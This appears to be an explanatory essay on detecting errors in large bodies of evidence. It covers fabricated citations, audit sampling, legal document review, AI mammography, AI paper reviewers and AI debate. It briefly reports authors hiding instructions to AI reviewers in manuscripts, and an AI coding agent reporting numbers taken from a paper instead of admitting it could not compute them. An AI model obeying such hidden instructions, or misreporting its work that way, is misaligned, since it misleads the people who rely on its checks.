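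GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the references in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Its staff examined the suspicious references by hand and listed 100 invented ones in 53 papers. Ansari (2026) sorted these by type in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. Sixty-six were entirely made up, and 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real title with the wrong authors. Four had a working identifier or link that led to a different paper, which could fool a reviewer who checked only that the link worked. Others were obviously fake, including one by "Firstname Lastname" and another by "John Smith and Jane Doe".

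Three to five reviewers had read each of these NeurIPS 2025 papers. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a statement in which the conference said it had told reviewers to flag such inventions, known as hallucinations.

Other conferences have had the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent event, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, rose from 3 in its 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

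Estimates of how many papers contain fabricated references differ by a factor of about five. GPTZero's count comes to about 1% of the NeurIPS papers. *GhostCite* (2026) examined 56,381 papers published at eight AI and computer-security conferences between 2020 and 2025, and 1.07% had invalid or fabricated references, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) has the highest figure. By Naito's summary, about one in twenty papers accepted at NeurIPS and the USENIX Security conference in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented.

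Much of that gap may exist because the counts use different definitions of an invented reference. Automatic checks raise many false alarms, because a real reference can fail to match a database when its link is broken or the software has garbled its text. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined references in surveys of AI research and, for this reason, sorted the unmatched ones into categories like these. The computing-education researchers could confirm only 30 of their 464 suspicious references as invented.

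These counts can't be converted into a detection rate, because nobody knows how many invented references reviewers caught. An invented reference is also usually less serious than a biased trial. NeurIPS pointed out that an author may have asked a model to format a reference to a real paper, in which case the research could be sound. But difficulty doesn't explain why reviewers missed these errors, because anyone can find out whether a paper exists by searching for its title, and a program can do this for a whole reference list. Most likely, none of the reviewers checked. Some may have skipped the references because they had four other papers to read, so volume could still have contributed.

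### Giving a reviewer one thing to check

If reviewers miss errors because they aren't looking for them, telling them what to look for might help, but a general reminder doesn't seem to be enough. Cochrane found that emailing reviewers reminders of the items on a reporting checklist probably has little or no effect on how completely the published papers report those items.

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested reviewers whose only task was to check how research was reported. They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial and gave each of them one manuscript that a medical journal had already sent for review. After some online training, the juniors used a tool called COBPeer to answer nine questions about the manuscript, with instructions to spend no more than 30 minutes.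 Chauvin and colleagues compared the juniors' answers with all the first-round comments from the journal's own reviewers, using the judgment of two experienced researchers as the correct answer.

Eight of the questions asked whether the paper reported essential information, such as how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments. The ninth asked whether the authors had switched their primary outcome, the main result they had said in advance they would use to judge the treatment. Authors who switch can pick whichever result looks best. The paper may give no sign of the switch, so a reviewer has to compare it with the trial's entry in a public register.

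| | The journal's reviewers | Juniors with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Switched outcomes: detection rate | 11% | 61% |
| Switched outcomes: false alarms where there was no switch | 2% | 23% |
| Missing information: detection rate | 20% | 86% |
| Missing information: false alarms where nothing was missing | 23% | 39% |

The juniors caught far more switched outcomes than the journal's reviewers but also raised many more false alarms. If 30 of 100 papers contained a switch, the journal's reviewers would flag about three of them, plus one sound paper. The juniors would flag 18, plus 16 sound papers, so nearly half of their flags would be wrong. An editor can check a flag against the register, so the extra false alarms may be acceptable. A clean review from the juniors would also be more informative. It would lower the chance that a paper has a switched outcome from 30% to 18%, while a clean review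 from the journal's reviewers would lower it only to 28%.

Ordinary peer review did worse on missing information. The journals' reviewers complained about 20% of the items that were incomplete and 23% of those that were complete, so their complaints didn't help an editor tell which were which. The juniors did distinguish them, though with many false alarms. Some of these probably arose because the tool counted an item as incomplete if any detail was missing, while the experienced researchers counted only gaps that would hinder someone combining the trial with others.

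Chauvin and colleagues changed several things at once, so the training, the tool or having a single task could have made the difference. The 61% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 77%. Still, the juniors had little time and less experience than the people they outperformed, so their advantage must have come from how they went about the task. *Discrepancy review* describes a trial run of a similar arrangement, in which a dedicated reviewer compares each manuscript with its registration. When two people made this comparison for the same manuscript, their reports mostly agreed on substantial discrepancies but less often on minor ones.

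Chauvin and colleagues propose that junior reviewers make these checks first so that experienced reviewers can focus on judging the science. The experienced reviewers would still have to find the harder errors. For example, COBPeer's item on how patients were assigned to treatments covers only whether the paper describes the method, so a paper that fully described a biased method would pass.

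## How auditors check a sample instead of the whole

Reviewers seem to find more errors when they have less to read and one specific thing to check. Auditors work this way by checking a sample and leaving most of the evidence unread. A company may record hundreds of thousands of sales a year. Its auditor picks perhaps a few dozen, compares each with the order, the shipping record and the payment, and draws a conclusion about all the sales.

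In the United States, the AICPA, the accountants' professional institute, sets the standards for auditing most private companies, and the PCAOB sets them for public ones. The AICPA's *AU-C 530 Audit Sampling* defines the population as everything the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. A sample is representative if checking it would lead to much the same conclusion as checking the whole population in the same way. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, auditors may accept some uncertainty when examining everything would cost too much relative to the harm a wrong conclusion could do.

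### Why a few hundred items can be enough

Suppose a company has 100,000 invoices, and an auditor needs three minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take 5,000 hours. If she has 15 hours, she can spend half a second on each invoice or check about 300 of them properly.

Those 300 are more informative than they sound. Let p be the share of invoices that are faulty. An invoice picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this probability to be no higher than b, the chance she will accept of missing the problem. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to b and solving for n gives

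n = ln(b) / ln(1 − p).

An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of missing an error rate of 1% needs to check 299 invoices (n = 298.1, rounded up). The formula doesn't include population size, so a sample of 299 works as well for ten million invoices as for 100,000. Under the PCAOB's standard, too, population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small.

Auditors usually test for error rates higher than 1%, especially when they check whether a company follows its own controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. The tolerable rate is the highest rate of lapses they would accept. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts at six large firms and calculated that the firms' policies implied samples of 22 to 59 items for these tests. The June 2026 manual from the US government's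 audit office (GAO, 2026) gives similar sizes.

| Tolerable rate | Accepted chance of missing the problem | Sample size by the formula | Published sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22 | 22 (Christensen and colleagues) |
| 5% | 20% | 32 | 32 (GAO) |
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 45 (GAO) |
| 5% | 5% | 59 | 58 (GAO), 59 (Christensen and colleagues) |

These sizes apply only if the auditor finds no lapses. At a 5% tolerable rate and a 10% accepted risk, GAO requires 78 items to allow for one lapse and 105 to allow for two.

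A clean sample supports a narrower conclusion than many readers would assume. The 5% is the chance of a clean sample if 1% of the invoices are faulty. This differs from the chance that 1% are faulty given a clean sample, as Johnstone pointed out about audit risk generally. Sampling is also a poor way to find errors. If 1,000 of the 100,000 invoices are faulty, a sample of 299 will contain about three of them, or 0.3%. That can be enough to show that the accounts have a problem, but it leaves about 997 faulty invoices to be found.

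### What the sample adds to other evidence

Auditors rarely rely on a sample alone. They also ask managers questions, test the company's controls and compare the accounts with what they expect, for example by checking whether sales rose in line with shipments. The PCAOB's standard includes an optional model that combines these sources by multiplying their risks, as in Kinney's example of three layers of checking.

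Suppose the auditor assumes that an error is certain to arise, that controls would miss it 50% of the time and that comparisons would miss it 30% of the time. The sample can then have a 33% chance of missing the error while the overall risk stays at 5%. At a 5% error rate, that reduces the sample from 59 items to 22. The firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed make similar reductions. One firm requires a confidence level of 95% for a sample when the other evidence is weak, but accepts only 30% when it is strong. At 30% confidence, the sample has a 70% chance of missing the problem. Most samples for checking individual transactions contained 10 to 100 items.

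This saves a lot of work, but the sample is too small if the other evidence is weaker than the auditor believes. If the comparisons in the example would have caught nothing, the overall risk is 17% instead of 5%.

### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

Giving every invoice the same chance of selection wastes effort when a few invoices account for most of the money. The AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017) describes a company that recorded $2 million of new equipment and other fixed assets. Five purchases made up $1.6 million of that total, and 400 smaller ones made up the rest. An auditor might examine all five large purchases and then decide whether to sample the other 400.

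Monetary-unit sampling makes this adjustment automatically, by treating each dollar as an item and examining whichever invoice contains it. According to Christensen and colleagues, it was the dominant method for checking transactions and balances. Here is a ledger of six invoices worth $10,000 in total:

| Invoice | Amount | Dollars it covers | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,200 | 1 to 1,200 | 48% |
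| B | $5,600 | 1,201 to 6,800 | 100% |
| C | $400 | 6,801 to 7,200 | 16% |
| D | $300 | 7,201 to 7,500 | 12% |
| E | $2,100 | 7,501 to 9,600 | 84% |
| F | $400 | 9,601 to 10,000 | 16% |

To select four dollars, the auditor divides $10,000 by four, which gives an interval of $2,500. She picks a random starting point between 1 and 2,500, say 900, and takes every 2,500th dollar from there: 900, 3,400, 5,900 and 8,400. These fall in invoices A, B (twice) and E, so checking three invoices covers $8,900 of the $10,000. Any invoice at least as large as the interval is certain to be in the sample.

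The same formula applies, but p is now the share of the recorded money that is false. If an auditor wants to rule out $500,000 of fictitious sales in a $50 million ledger, p is 1% and she needs to sample 299 dollars, whether the fraud consists of a few large invoices or thousands of small ones.

Sampling in proportion to recorded amounts is much worse at finding amounts that are too low than ones that are too high. A $50,000 debt recorded as $500 is a hundredth as likely to be selected as it should be, and an unrecorded debt can't be selected at all. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should therefore look for omissions in a different source. For example, they can sample payments made after the year end to find unrecorded debts, or shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

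### Faults that the auditor sees and doesn't recognise

Everything so far concerns sampling risk, the chance that the selected items don't represent the rest. Auditors call every other source of wrong conclusions nonsampling risk. The most important one here is that an auditor may examine a faulty item and miss the fault.

If d is the auditor's detection rate, each item she picks has a probability of pd of being faulty and of her noticing. The sample size becomes

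n = ln(b) / ln(1 − pd).

If 1% of items contain an error and an auditor recognises half the errors she sees, she needs to check 598 items, not 299, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she checks only 299 because she assumes she would recognise every error, her chance of finding none is 22%, not 5%. At a detection rate of about 30%, which is what the BMJ's reviewers achieved for major errors, she would need to check 998.

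Checking an invoice against a shipping record is much easier than judging a clinical trial, so auditors probably catch a larger share of errors on routine tests than trial reviewers do. If auditors catch 90% of the errors in the items they check, the chance of missing the problem after 299 items rises only to 6.7%. The stated assurance is therefore roughly right for simple comparisons, but it could be badly wrong for judgments such as whether a customer will pay.

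A larger sample also helps only if the auditor has some chance of recognising the fault each time she sees it. Suppose all the faulty invoices carry the same forged signature, which only half of auditors would recognise. The other half would pass every faulty invoice, so an auditor picked at random has at least a 50% chance of missing the fraud, however many invoices she checks.

Auditing standards mention nonsampling risk but leave it out of their calculations. The PCAOB acknowledges that an auditor can check every item and still miss a material error. But the version of its standard in force until December 15, 2026 says good planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk "to a negligible level", and the model in its appendix assumes that they have. The tables for choosing a sample size have no entry for the auditor's detection rate.

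### How auditors choose what to check

The formula also requires random selection, but many auditors don't select at random. They often use haphazard selection, in which they pick items by eye while trying not to favour any. Both the PCAOB and the AICPA allow it.

People aren't very good at picking representative samples themselves. In *The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population*, Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001) asked 142 people to pick haphazard samples from two populations. According to the researchers' summary in the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 22* (2001), the participants were final-year accounting students choosing among simulated vouchers and items in inventory bins. The size and location of the items influenced what they picked. Some experts had recommended doubling the sample to make up for such bias, but larger samples didn't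 change the bias significantly for one population and reduced it only slightly for the other.

Picking from a list causes similar problems. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013) summarises three experiments in which haphazard samples from lists differed from random samples in several ways. The researchers had expected this because people try to save effort, aim for variety and respond to how an entry looks.

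Working auditors may be more careful than students, but few have learned to correct for these habits. *Sampling practices of auditors in public accounting, industry, and government* (Hall, 2002) reports a survey in which most sampling was nonstatistical. Fewer than 10% of respondents had any training in reducing bias, and none used it. All six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues allowed haphazard selection for checking transactions. Three required a larger sample when auditors used it, but Hall and colleagues' experiment suggests this would do little good.

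If the auditor is half as likely to pick a faulty invoice as any other, the effect is the same as halving her detection rate, and checking 299 items again leaves a 22% chance of missing the problem. If she also recognises only half of the faulty invoices she picks, the chance rises to 47%.

Auditors can also misread a sample after choosing it well. In an example from the PCAOB's standard, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. She has checked a twentieth of the items, so she estimates that overstatements in the whole account total $60,000. An expert at one of the six firms told Christensen and colleagues that teams sometimes fail to make this estimate because the error in the sample looks small. Some firms also allowed auditors to treat an error as a one-off and leave it out of the estimate, while one firm prohibited this.

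Auditors may also be tempted to keep sampling until the result improves. Two firms let their auditors double the sample after finding a lapse and accept the control if they find no more. GAO tells its auditors not to judge an extended sample by the original tables. Doubling the sample does only modest harm if auditors do it only after a single lapse. With an initial sample of 22, it raises the chance of accepting a control that fails 10% of the time from 9.8% to 12.2%.

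### What inspectors find in finished audits

The PCAOB inspects the work of audit firms. Its most widely quoted figure is the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) lists the rates the PCAOB published in August 2026 for the six largest firms.

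| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. EY credits its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that a more lenient regulator may explain the drop. The post puts the odds of such a large drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000 and calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14 to 17%. It also notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. Its author admits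 that this explanation is speculative because the inspection process is confidential.

But low rates are not new. The Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Inspectors still found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). This is evidence against inspectors being lenient in general, but they could still be lenient towards the largest firms.

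None of these rates estimates how many audits are deficient. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, read only parts of each one, and change their focus from year to year. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, they selected 48 for risk, 12 at random and 4 to study particular topics. All three deficient audits were among those chosen for risk. The 12 random audits had no reported deficiencies of this kind, but by the formula above, that result rules out only deficiency rates above 22% at the usual 5% risk.

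A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. The CAQ, an audit industry body, counted one corrected set of accounts among the 312 audits inspected at the six firms (CAQ, 2026). That count may understate how many accounts were wrong, since inspectors see the auditor's files but not the company's books and often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong.

In one audit described in the Deloitte report, the sample was too small because the auditors had relied on a company control without testing whether the prices it used were accurate. In another, they used a company report without checking its accuracy. Over three years, the inspectors cited auditing standards 59 times in describing Deloitte's serious deficiencies, and only two of those citations were to the standard on sampling. The inspectors mostly objected to what Deloitte's auditors had tested or failed to test,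 and a larger sample would not have fixed those problems.

### Rare, concentrated and hidden faults

Sampling is weakest when very few items are faulty. If ten of the 100,000 invoices are false, a random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about 26,000, or 95,000 if only one were false. This risk is usually acceptable in an ordinary audit, because ten typical invoices wouldn't mislead investors and monetary-unit sampling would probably catch ten enormous ones. It isn't acceptable when a single fault could change the conclusion, as one transcript of dangerous behaviour might in a test of an AI system.

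Faults concentrated in one location are a problem mainly when the auditor samples only some locations. Suppose 100 branches have 1,000 invoices each, and all the invoices from one branch are false. A random sample of 299 invoices from the combined list has a 95% chance of including a false one. But if the auditor saves time by choosing ten branches at random and checking 30 invoices at each, she has a 90% chance of missing the bad branch entirely. GAO allows auditors to treat several locations as one population only if the locations share a single system of controls.

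Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with, but random selection prevents a dishonest manager from putting false invoices where the auditor won't look. Haphazard selection offers less protection because people's habits are easier to predict. GAO also guards against convenient gaps in the records by generally requiring auditors to count a selected item as a fault if they cannot check it in any suitable way.

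But a manager who can forge an invoice can often forge the shipping record too. If the forgeries fool the auditor 95% of the time, she needs to sample 5,990 invoices to have a 95% chance of catching a fraud affecting 1% of invoices. If they always fool her, no sample is large enough, and reading every invoice would not help either, because she can't recognise the false ones. She would need evidence that the manager doesn't control, such as a direct reply from the customer.

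### Testing every transaction by computer

Computers can remove sampling risk from some tests by checking every item, for example by comparing every invoice with its shipping record. Auditors call this full-population testing. *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling* (Huang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a company's purchases as an alternative to sampling. It suits rare faults best, because the program checks every invoice, including the few false ones. The comparison won't detect a forged invoice if the shipping record has been forged to match.

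People still have to examine whatever the program flags. The FRC's *Addressing Exceptions in the use of Audit Data Analytics*, guidance from the UK's audit regulator, reports that many auditors struggle with the large number of outliers these tools produce. Suppose a program flags all ten false invoices and also 2% of the sound ones. The auditor would then have about 2,010 exceptions to examine, which would take her about 500 hours at 15 minutes each.

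She could check a random sample of the exceptions instead. If she picks 299 of them, she has about an 80% chance of including at least one false invoice, compared with 3% when she sampled from the full list. That figure assumes the program flagged the false invoices, and even then she would expect to miss eight or nine of the ten.

*Rule induction from exceptions and outliers for continuous auditing* (Tojiboyev, 2025) proposes using the errors that auditors confirm among the exceptions to write new rules for the program. This could make later lists more useful by directing auditors to risks they had not known about. But a type of error that auditors consistently overlook would never lead to a new rule, because the rules would come only from confirmed errors.

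## Letting machines read first

A program that compares invoices with shipping records follows a rule that someone wrote in advance. Newer software can learn from examples what people are looking for, or read a document and comment on it. If it does this well, it could go through an entire evidence file and point people to the parts most likely to contain a problem. It could find one bad item among thousands, which a random sample would probably miss.

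### Finding documents for a lawsuit

Lawyers have used this approach the longest. In US lawsuits, each side can demand the other's documents on a subject, which may mean searching millions of emails. The traditional method is to hire people to read everything. In technology-assisted review, people judge a small share of the documents, and software uses their judgments to select the others worth reading.

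Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared the two methods using a 2009 exercise run by a US government standards institute. Teams received 836,165 emails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron, along with mock requests for documents on subjects such as shredding. Cormack's team at the University of Waterloo handled four requests in these steps:

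1. People searched the collection and marked the documents they found as relevant or irrelevant. They judged about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each.
2. The team used these judgments to train a program first developed to filter spam. The program estimated how likely each remaining document was to be relevant.
3. People worked down the list from the most likely document, judging about 50,000 at three seconds each. They sometimes went back to searching when they learned something new.
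4. The team estimated how many relevant documents remained further down the list and used this to decide where to stop.

A person looked at every document before the team handed it over. The work took 118 hours, or about 30 hours per request. Reading the whole collection once at 22 seconds a document would have taken about 5,100 hours.

A second team, from the company H5, handled one request by writing many very narrow searches and testing them on samples. For comparison, law students and professional document reviewers had judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Grossman and Cormack used these judgments to estimate how well the human reviewers would have done on the whole collection. A senior lawyer settled the judgments that teams disputed.

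| Average over five requests | Technology-assisted review | People reading everything (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | 77% | 59% |
| Selected documents that were relevant | 85% | 32% |
| Documents that people had to read | 1.9% | 100% |

The difference in relevant documents found is not statistically significant. It came from two of the five requests, and the methods did about equally well on the other three. The evidence is stronger that technology-assisted review selected far fewer irrelevant documents and needed about a fiftieth of the reading.

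Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed and judged 65% of these misses to be plain mistakes and only 4% open to argument. One reviewer looking for documents about shredding had rejected an email whose sender wrote, "I'll be shredding 'till 11am". People also overestimate how much their searches find. In an older study that Grossman and Cormack describe, searchers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents when they had found 20%.

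The comparison shows how well good teams can do rather than how a typical team would do, because Grossman and Cormack picked the two teams out of eleven that they expected to do best. Cormack had also worked on one of the two.

Checking what the software leaves unread is also hard. Waterloo's results on one request imply that the team missed about 560 of roughly 2,500 relevant documents, more than a fifth. Even if all 560 were among the 830,000 documents nobody read, an auditor's usual check, a random sample of 299 from that pile, would have an 82% chance of containing none of them.

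### Screening mammograms

The best evidence for letting machines read first comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI software first scored each examination for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also pointed out suspicious findings to the radiologists.

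In a breast screening trial, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading (p = 0.03). Both groups had false alarms in 1.5% of women without cancer. About 90% of the examinations in the AI group needed only one radiologist, which cut reading work by 44% in the trial's interim results, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

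This trial avoids most of the problems with measuring detection. The errors were natural, the radiologists were doing their ordinary work, and the researchers waited to see which women developed cancer. They counted a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnosed it before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one.

Even so, the trial doesn't clearly show that AI support reduced the number of missed cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The detection rates imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so without AI, many of the extra ones would probably have gone undetected throughout follow-up. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused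 harm.

Other countries have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, with fewer false alarms and a third less reading. In a German study of about 463,000 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

### AI reviewers of research papers

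The radiologists and lawyers in these studies were looking for one kind of thing, but a reviewer of a research paper has to notice many kinds of error, including some nobody has listed in advance.

In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, the best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Combining different systems raised the total to 93, but running the same model three times found nothing new. The best system cost about 30 cents a paper. The BMJ's human reviewers caught about 30% of major errors, but those were different errors in different papers, and no people took Litvak's test.

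Checking the output would take much more work than producing it. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Roughly seven of the comments on each paper identified a planted error. Nobody checked whether the others identified real problems or were false alarms. An editor who spent five minutes on each comment would need more than four hours per paper, about twice as long as journal reviewers usually spend on the whole review.

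One of the omissions that every system missed was a statement Litvak had deleted from a paper, in which the authors said they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked. Software that directs people to suspicious passages is weak at catching omissions like this, because there is no passage to point to.

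Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured whether AI reviewers' criticisms are right, which Litvak could not do. They collected the original human reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

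GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining correctness, importance and supporting evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. No human reviewer had mentioned about a quarter of the issues that the AI reviewers raised.

The comparison probably makes the AI reviewers look better than they are. Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained an average of nine, including minor suggestions that lower a reviewer's score. A high score also doesn't mean a high detection rate, because nobody knew how many problems each paper had.

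Two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer may add less than a second person would. This seems to conflict with Litvak's finding that different systems caught different errors, but his systems made dozens of comments per paper, while models limited to five comments may all choose the most prominent problems. The scientists also found that the AI reviewers, unlike the human reviewers, often didn't know the accepted methods of a subfield, lost track of material spread over several files, or treated minor issues as serious. Losing track across files is especially worrying when the task is to read a large evidence file.

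False alarms can use up the time that AI review is supposed to save. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Projects accepted 45% of the changes that only AI tools had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. These may have been different kinds of change, so AI review may not have caused the gap. But the researchers also examined 98 abandoned changes that only AI tools had reviewed. In 60% of them, fewer than a third of the comments concerned a significant problem. The researchers identified such comments partly by keywords, a crude method.

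One way to reduce false alarms is to have one AI model look for errors and another check each suspected error. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI-written solutions to hard mathematics problems, where most of the solutions can be wrong. The first model examines the whole solution and then smaller and smaller parts of it. The second decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. People then read only the solutions that pass.

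Compared with taking a vote among several AI judgments, this method cut the number of wrong solutions reaching people by 46% on average, while rejecting correct ones at the same low rate. Further training of the checking model increased the reduction to 57%. On research-level problems, with the filter allowed to reject 5% of correct solutions, voting removed 36% of the wrong ones and the trained system removed 62%. If one solution in ten is correct, an expert would have to read ten solutions to find a correct one without a filter, about seven after voting, and between four and five with the trained system. Even with the trained system, most of the solutions she read would contain errors.

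Tests like these may also overstate how well AI reviewers will work once authors know that AI is reviewing their papers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* that some authors have already hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

### Experts working with an AI model

When a machine has read the evidence first, people may accept its output without checking it enough. This tendency, called automation bias, could make a person and a machine together perform worse than the person alone, even if the machine is often right.

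*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment with experts. The researchers randomly assigned 288 participants, all researchers themselves, in 103 teams, to work without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or under ChatGPT's direction. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper and look for errors in its code and data. Members of the AI-led teams were not supposed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

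| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams could have ignored ChatGPT, yet they found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the paper's claims) as the teams without it. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The difference in minor errors was not statistically significant, and the researchers found no sign that using AI led to more false alarms.

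Automation bias could explain the missed errors, but the trial doesn't establish that it did. Teams may also have lost time writing prompts and correcting ChatGPT's mistakes. Among the AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more found more errors. That difference could be due to chance, but if relying on ChatGPT were the main problem, one would expect those teams to have found fewer.

The trial took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and AI systems have since become much better at reproducing results. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave AI agents the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, completed 93% of 221 tasks without human help and got every task right for 78% of the papers. Almost all of these tasks were known to be possible, so the 78% isn't directly comparable with the 37% for AI-led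 teams. The agents only had to run the code and report the results, so the study doesn't show that newer AI would help people find major errors.

AI agents can also rely too much on a published paper. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and Claude Code recognised this every time when it had only the replication files. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave it the published paper, it was right only 63% of the time, because it tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that it couldn't calculate one. An agent checking a claim should therefore work from the data before it sees the conclusion.

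Hiding the machine's results from human readers can protect against automation bias in the same way. In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the examination went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, these three readings worked better than conventional reading. This saves less work than the Swedish arrangement because two people still read every mammogram.

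### Critiques and debate

An AI model can also write an argument against a claim instead of only flagging it, leaving a person to judge the argument. The simplest version is a critique, which is a list of possible flaws in a piece of work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries in research published in 2022, and in AI-written code in work from 2024. The models sometimes invented problems, so people still had to check the critiques.

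In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it when one of the systems points it out.

Early tests of debate gave mixed results. Short debates did not help judges in 2022 experiments with long reading passages. In 2023, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Researchers found in 2024 that this advantage shrank when the judge could see all the evidence. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the judge the right passage. That could still help a reviewer whose file is too long to read, since most of it is in effect hidden from her.

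*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most recent evidence on human judges. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, and then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the broader topic.

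The judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it (p = 0.03). A single AI adviser arguing for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, did not help. Accuracy was 51% before the advice and 49% after. When the researchers combined several judges' answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

These results are encouraging but fairly weak. The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, or about 100 in each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Judges who read a debate still chose the wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also non-experts reading a page of argument about a factual question, which is very different from experts judging an evidence file.

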